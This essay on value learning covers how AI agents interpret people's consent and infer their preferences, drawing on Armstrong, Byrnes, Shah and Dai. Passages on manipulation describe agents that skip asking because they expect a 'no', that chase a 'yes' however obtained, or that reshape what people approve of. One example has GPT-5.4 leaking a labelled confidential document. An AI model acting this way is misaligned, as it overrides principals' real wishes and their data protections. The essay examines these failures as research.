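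| Let the AI inform her but not care what she ends up wanting | An AI that doesn't care what she ends up believing will explain badly |
| Have the AI learn which kinds of influence people approve of | The AI could gradually change what people approve of |

Max Harms, who suggested the first proposal as a stopgap, accepts that it discourages harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. The second proposal is still largely open to the collapse argument, because an agent would need to know where a person's reflection leads before it could tell whether a question was fair.

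Byrnes is writing about very capable AI systems that would have to explain new and difficult things to people. For an agent with a query, the third proposal looks better than he allows, because the agent can care a great deal whether the nurse understands the contract without caring whether she signs it. He would reply that beliefs and desires are entangled, and the agent does influence her decision when it chooses which clauses to explain. But it doesn't have to choose them to influence her decision, and a developer can partly control whether it does by not rewarding it for her signature.

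Disclosure is another partial test. In the discussion with Armstrong, Shah suggested that an AI could tell a user who is reading a one-sided argument that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite. An agent could do the same with its own questions by telling the nurse, "You might answer differently if I had begun with your parents." A commenter doubted that such warnings would help for long, since there will nearly always be a persuasive case on the other side, and it may not be safe to read that one either. That worry seems serious for arguments optimised to persuade, but for an ordinary choice between two jobs, the warning takes one sentence, and she can ask to hear the questions again in the other order.

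## What an AI must know about people to understand their answers

An agent can misunderstand a sincere answer to a fair question. It has to work out what the principal meant and which later cases her answer covers. Her words alone rarely determine either, so the agent also relies on what it already believes about her and about people in general. Armstrong, Byrnes and Shah disagree mainly about how much it has to believe beforehand.

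### What a "yes" covers

Suppose an agent tidying a company's shared folders asks its principal about old files, and she replies, "Yes, you may delete the old files." "Old" could mean created long ago, not opened for a long time, or replaced by a newer version. She could mean the folder on her screen or every folder the agent can reach. She could be allowing one clean-up or one every month, and she may or may not mean the backups too. Her reply therefore has 24 possible readings (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), and the agent could act on any of them and claim that she had agreed.

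The agent could ask four more questions, but it would have to interpret each answer too. People seldom ask each other these questions, because they know or can guess why somebody wants the files gone. If the disk is full, the working copies should go and the backups on another disk should stay. If a former customer has asked the company to erase her records, the backups have to go too, and so does a file from last week if her name is in it. So "Why do you want them gone?" may be a better question than the other four together, but only if the agent knows what people with that reason usually want.

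A cautious agent could act on the narrowest reading. Suppose 400 files are old by creation date, 250 by last use and 90 because something replaced them, and 60 are old in all three ways. The agent deletes those 60, leaves the backups alone and asks about the rest when convenient. This is a good default for permissions, since a file wrongly kept can be deleted tomorrow. For prohibitions, the cautious reading is the widest one. An agent told "Don't delete the payroll spreadsheet" should also not move it to where the payroll program can't find it. But an agent that reads its permission narrowly leaves the former customer's records in the backups. To choose between a narrow and a wide reading, the agent has to know which mistake would be worse.

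The AI also has to know what the principal believed when she answered. If she thought the folder held only drafts, her "yes" doesn't extend to the signed contracts in it. Tracking her beliefs may take less than a full theory of mind. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that a creature could track, within limits, what others see, know and falsely believe without having the concepts of seeing, knowing and believing. An agent could do something similar by recording which files it had shown her and treating her "yes" as covering only those.

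New cases keep turning up after a person answers. Somebody may copy a file from 2015 into the folder this morning, and the agent has to decide whether the copy is old. Armstrong calls this kind of problem concept extrapolation. AXRP illustrates it with a program that recognises hot dogs and then gets a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread. The agent can ask about the copied file, but it can't ask about every file that is slightly different from the last, so it has to extend most answers to new cases by itself.

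### Opposite wishes behind the same behaviour

The agent might hope to learn the right reading by watching what the principal does with her own files. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching is enough without some further assumption. They describe a person by two things, a reward function, which scores how much she wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions:

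behaviour = planner(reward function)

The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both of the others. Take a principal who always keeps her thesis and deletes everything else. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | to keep her thesis | fairly sensibly |
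| Indifferent | nothing at all | by fixed habit, whatever she wants |
| Self-justifying | to do exactly what she does | perfectly |
| Reversed | to be rid of her thesis | by always choosing what is worst for her |

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't separate them, but they have different implications for what a helper should do. If the disk is failing and the agent can rescue only one file, it should save the thesis under the ordinary explanation and anything else under the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, for any plan the agent adopts, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which the plan loses at least half as much as the worst possible plan would.

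Scientists with several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the indifferent and self-justifying ones contain almost nothing else. The ordinary explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, a complete account of somebody's wants and biases has to include the effect of irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, on what they will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed explanation is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it is about as long.

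The proof covers only programming languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable, because program length depends on the language and anybody could invent one in which the ordinary explanation is shortest. They also only conjecture that the ordinary explanation is longer than the useless ones. They support this with the variety of human judgements about what is rational, which differ between cultures and sometimes change when somebody hears an argument. Their result about the reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture.

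Asking people what they want doesn't avoid this result, because answering a question is also behaviour. The proof holds even if the agent knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, including how she would answer any question. On the reversed explanation, in which she acts against her own preferences, she says "Yes, delete them" because she would hate to have them deleted.

A partly wrong planner is a more realistic danger than the reversed explanation, which nobody is likely to build into an agent. Many methods for learning what people want assume that people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. Suppose a principal approves 97 of 100 similar requests. If she reads them all, this model implies that approving is worth about 3.5 units more to her than refusing, a strong preference. If she clicks "yes" without looking,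 the same 97 approvals reveal nothing about her preference, but an agent using this model would still confidently infer a strong one.

### What fills the gap

An AI also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as acting roughly sensibly. People agree about each other's wishes fairly often. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share such assumptions, and they can't have learned them from observation alone. In the files example, useful assumptions might be that people want to keep work that took them years, that a "yes" after reading the list is consent, and that a "yes, whatever" during a phone call is much weaker.

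In a comment on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong later went further, telling a reader that even a perfect simulation of someone's brain wouldn't reveal their preferences, which are "an interpretation of that system, not a fact about that system". The reader replied that he knows his own preferences, so the information must be somewhere in his brain. Armstrong answered that somebody still has to point to the right part of the brain, or supply enough examples with labels such as "this person is happy" or "she failed to get what she wanted". The two positions seem compatible, because the information can be in the brain and still be unreadable to anyone who doesn't know where to look.

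Labels can rule out bad explanations. "She is better off with the thesis than without it" rules out the indifferent and the reversed explanations. "Deleting those photographs was a mistake" rules out the self-justifying one, in which she never makes mistakes. But each bad explanation can be patched to fit a label, for example by supposing that she wants to do whatever she does except on the day she deleted the photographs. So a handful of labels doesn't settle which explanation is right, and nobody knows how many would. Armstrong says it is unclear whether closing the gap takes a few trivial assumptions or many detailed and subtle ones.

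Human writing is full of such labels. Novels describe characters regretting things, and product reviews explain what the buyer had hoped for. A language model is trained on enormous numbers of these. Developers who then train it to follow instructions as people intend them add the assumption that the words mean what people mean by them. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt that a language model can understand an ordinary answer, but more reason to doubt that it could work out, from human text alone, whose idea of a mistake is right when people disagree.

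### Whether a person could help an alien

Armstrong once doubted that a human, Alice, could help a sufficiently strange alien by asking it questions. Rohin Shah commented that Alice should first learn the alien's theory of mind and be very conservative until she had. He found it surprising that a very intelligent Alice might be unable to learn it.

Armstrong replied with a story that swaps the roles, with an alien Alice studying humans. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and when emotional than when calm. In her own species, the sincere statements are those made in public under strong emotion, so she concludes that the same is true of humans. She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to serve them, so their conduct matches the praise. Some people even write calmly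 about how authentic strong emotion is, which she takes as an honest admission in an otherwise unreliable mode.

Then the humans try to correct the alien Alice. They explain her error calmly and in private, so she discounts what they say. She may even agree politely, since she thinks a calm private agreement commits nobody to anything. When the humans understand the problem, they make their case in public with a great show of feeling, which sounds forced because it is. Alice refines her theory to say that people are also insincere when they make a public show of opinions they hold calmly in private. This refinement is true, and it makes her harder to correct.

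This matters for asking because she can have as many answers as she wants and still misread them all in the same direction. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, an earlier post, likewise predicts that if humans and aliens met, each would judge the other's motives in ways the other found incorrect, however much information they had.

Readers raised several objections to the story:

- The alien Alice is overconfident. Faced with such a strange species, she ought to be so uncertain that she does nothing drastic. Armstrong answered that her predictions of what people will do might be excellent, better than people's own, so ordinary checks would give her no reason for doubt.
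- She could test her theory by finding a fact that people had a motive to lie about and seeing whether their public or private statements were true. Armstrong answered that human psychologists who devise such tests begin with a human theory of mind.
- She could ignore talk and watch how humans use scarce resources such as energy. Armstrong answered that she would conclude people don't want to be rich, since they pass up so many chances of profit that are obvious to her. The reader then suggested modelling what people have and haven't noticed, and Armstrong remarked that the assumptions were piling up.
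- Somebody has to give an AI labelled examples of good and bad outcomes anyway, and these would presumably show it which kind of speech to trust.

The test with the lie seems better than Armstrong allows. The alien Alice could use it to learn which kind of speech is more accurate about plain facts, such as who broke a window, since she wouldn't need a human theory of mind to check the window. The result would be some evidence, but not proof, that the same kind of speech is more honest about wishes. The objection about labels seems right for any AI that people build, because its designers can supply labels, but Alice has to start with none.

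The story shows that a misreading can survive conversation, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Armstrong isn't sure that the problem is unsolvable. He distinguishes a strong claim, that Alice couldn't learn the alien's mind even with unlimited time, from a weak one, that she couldn't do it in a reasonable time even with a lot of resources. The weak claim is the relevant one for an agent with a job to do.

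Shah's advice to be conservative in the meantime is sensible for a visitor, who can sit still and watch. But Alice can be conservative only about things she recognises as drastic. If the aliens take silence as a declaration of war, saying nothing will be a serious mistake. Shah expects a catastrophic mistake only if the aliens have very unusual values, such as regarding saying one particular word as the worst thing that could happen. Current language models are better placed than either Alice because they learned from human writing. They are more like the alien Alice when they deal with one unusual person, such as a principal who says "fine" only when she is angry.

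### How much the agent has to know

Armstrong thinks that an agent able to judge every trade-off in making tea, such as whether it may wake the baby with the kettle, "may as well be fully aligned". A reader suggested that morally neutral effects might be easier to recognise than improvements. Armstrong answered that even a neutral act usually has some good and some bad effects, which the agent has to weigh to see that they balance.

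His answer holds for an agent that acts whenever the balance is acceptable, but it is weaker for one that may refuse. Byrnes's cautious assistant has to know that people may mind if making tea wakes the baby, but not whether the tea is worth it. It can then ask or leave the kettle alone.

Byrnes also wanted the assistant to act only when several lines of evidence agree: it has seen Alice do something similar, it has seen other people do it while Alice watched and seemed happy, and it has asked her and she said it was fine. If each of these wrongly reassures the assistant one time in 20, and their errors are unrelated, all three will mislead it together one time in 8,000. But the assistant interprets all three using the same theory of mind. If it misreads Alice in general, taking her politeness for pleasure, it may get all three wrong at once, and then the rate is back near one in 20.

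Armstrong and Byrnes disagree partly because Armstrong counts what the agent has to know, while Byrnes counts the work its designers have to do, which he thinks is small for widely shared norms and large for one person's quirks. Shah adds that the knowledge already exists, and in 2021 he suspected that GPT-3 might know more about human values than he did. So an agent may need a great deal of knowledge, as Armstrong says, but get most of it with little work from its designers, as Byrnes and Shah say. The rest is about the principal's quirks, which are what the principal can most easily answer questions about.

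Other writers also think that safety demands less than an ideal set of values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that an AI's strange drives will lead to catastrophe once it becomes powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but is less worried than they are, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, because people don't have to build AIs with long-term goals that would still be good if pursued extremely hard. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* distinguishes a future much better than today's, which its plan might or might not bring about, from an optimally good one, which would be "a much narrower target to hit". Neither position shows how much an agent must know about human values to produce a good result, but both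 weaken the inference that an agent that must know some values must know all of them precisely.

### Five cases put to Shah

Shah expects that cases in which a very competent AI fails for lack of some human value will be unlikely, or that the AI can leave them to the person, or that they won't matter much. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, answered him with five cases:

| Dai's case | Shah's answer | Dai's reply |
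|---|---|---|
| A friend sends a new moral argument, but a hostile AI may have compromised the friend | Explain the danger to the user and follow their decision | Users will be either compromised or cut off from discussing philosophy |
| The user asks for help in becoming more faithful to a religion or cause | Help, perhaps after a warning, since few people will fix bad values for good | People gain status by showing loyalty, so many may do it |
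| The user fears living in a simulation whose makers punish disobedience | The user and the AI should try to resolve the threat | That takes philosophy, which AIs may be worse at than mathematics |
| Many AIs merge by averaging their goals, so each user has to state theirs as a formula | The AIs can find other ways to cooperate | People with simple goals will merge first and gain an advantage |
| Somebody threatens to create vast simulated suffering unless the user hands over most of their resources | Laws may prevent such threats | The laws would have to be very intrusive |

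Shah said that most of these are not the kind of failure he meant, because the difficulty isn't in knowing which outcomes are bad. That distinction is fair, but for the person who wants to become more faithful, that is the difficulty. Their request is clear, but it raises the same uncertainty about duration as the old files did. The AI has to decide whether today's "yes" may bind a person who might later have wanted to change their mind. Asking them again doesn't help much, because they will sincerely say that it may.

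Dai argued that people who are unsure what they value are easier to threaten. If they knew that it is wrong to care only about reducing suffering, they could ignore a threat to cause suffering and use the same resources to create enough happy lives to outweigh it. Shah agreed that full knowledge of human values could help avoid significant risks here in a way that an AI merely trying to help would not. But the person in the example lacks that knowledge too, so the AI could not get it by asking them.

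They also disagreed about how much such cases matter. In figures he called "very fake", Shah guessed that AIs failing to try to do what people want is about 100 times as likely to threaten humanity's future as AI persuasion is. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. Those estimates are too far apart to resolve the disagreement, but all five cases involve far more powerful AI systems, or a far stranger world, than asking a user about files does. For an agent that tidies folders, Shah's three-way answer looks mostly right.

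### What things are for

A commenter on Christiano's account of narrow and ambitious value learning objected that an agent learning only someone's current goals may learn that she values dollars. If the dollar then loses most of its value, the agent might sell her other possessions to get more dollars. The commenter asked how an agent could tell what resources are worth in a new situation without at least a rough idea of what they are ultimately for.

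Shah replied that by default the agent wouldn't notice the change and the user would need to give it more data, though he thought it quite possible that the agent could work out when it needed more. He expected priorities to shift slowly, so an agent could carry on for a while, keep options open where it was unsure and ask later. The commenter doubted that "keep options open" is simple enough for such an agent to learn. It looks simple to people because they know what the options are for. In the same way, someone who understands multiplication can easily extend a big multiplication table, but someone who has memorised it as a list of facts can't add a row.

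Shah then agreed that the agent should have some idea of people's ultimate goals. It should at least predict that they don't want to die and that they prefer happiness to suffering. The agent could use this knowledge to understand their smaller goals without trying to maximise the ultimate ones.

The concession makes narrow value learning less narrow, and it applies even to the simplest answers. Suppose the principal tells her agent to keep $5,000 in her account for emergencies, and prices double. An agent that treats the number as the instruction keeps $5,000, but one that knows the money is there to cover three months' rent and food can tell that it now covers six weeks, and ask whether she wants more. The agent needs to know this purpose to have a reason to ask, but it doesn't need to know everything she hopes to do with her life.

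### Knowing that it should ask

An agent can understand all of this and still not ask. In one small example, GPT-5.4 read out a confidentiality label and then produced the protected document. Byrnes separates the problem of aiming an AI's motivation at a chosen target from the problem of choosing that target. He thinks the two overlap relatively little and that researchers should work on both at once.

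Asking can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different remedy:

| Failure | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know that it should ask | It takes the cat for a cushion | More knowledge of what people care about |
| It knows and doesn't ask | It expects a "no" and wants to finish the job | Training or design that changes what it aims for |
| It asks and wants the wrong thing from the answer | It wants to hear "yes", however it gets it | Making it care about what the "yes" is evidence of |

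The last two failures become more dangerous as the agent learns more about people, because an agent that understands the principal well knows when and how to ask to get her consent. A reader of Armstrong's argument listed the last failure among the alignment problems that seemed to have little to do with human values in particular, and described the problem as getting the machine to look where someone is pointing and not at the finger.

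The two problems aren't fully separate. To make an agent care about what the principal meant, its designers need the agent to contain a fairly accurate representation of what she meant. Armstrong adds that if an AI that works by seeking feedback ever causes a disaster, the cause will probably be an answer it misinterpreted or a question that was manipulative or dangerous. But some disasters would happen because the AI failed to ask a question.

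### Learning and asking by turns

Armstrong suggested that the agent learn values partly from people's answers and partly by other methods, with each improving the other. New assistants learn a job in much this way, and combining the methods would explain how an agent could start with modest knowledge and end with a lot.

Whether the cycle helps depends on how accurately the agent reads people at the start. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the principal minds losing old drafts. It collects 101 separate signs, such as remarks and approvals, and goes with the majority. If it reads each sign correctly 60% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If it reads each one correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and the agent will still be confident. The alien Alice is in the second position, so each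 further conversation takes her further from the truth.

So the agent doesn't need to know much about the drafts before its first question, but it has to interpret people correctly more often than not. A language model surely meets that standard for most plain answers from most people. It could still fail for a particular principal or kind of answer, such as an approval given late in a long day, and a high average accuracy would hide this.

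An agent can't find out which side of the line it is on by comparing its readings only with each other, so it needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the same interpretation. The principal can provide it if the agent tells her what it is about to do with her answer, for example, "I'll delete 60 drafts last opened before 2020 and leave the backups." Checking a plan is usually easier for her than anticipating how somebody will interpret her. The agent should also start with matters where a misreading does little harm. If it moves the drafts to a holding folder for a month and she comes looking for one, it learns that it misread her and she loses nothing.

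Neither measure makes the agent care about what the principal wants. Each round only gives it more information about her wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes will use the information to serve them better, but one that cares only about her approval will use it to get approval with less trouble. Armstrong's mixture leaves motivation to the "other methods", which he doesn't specify.
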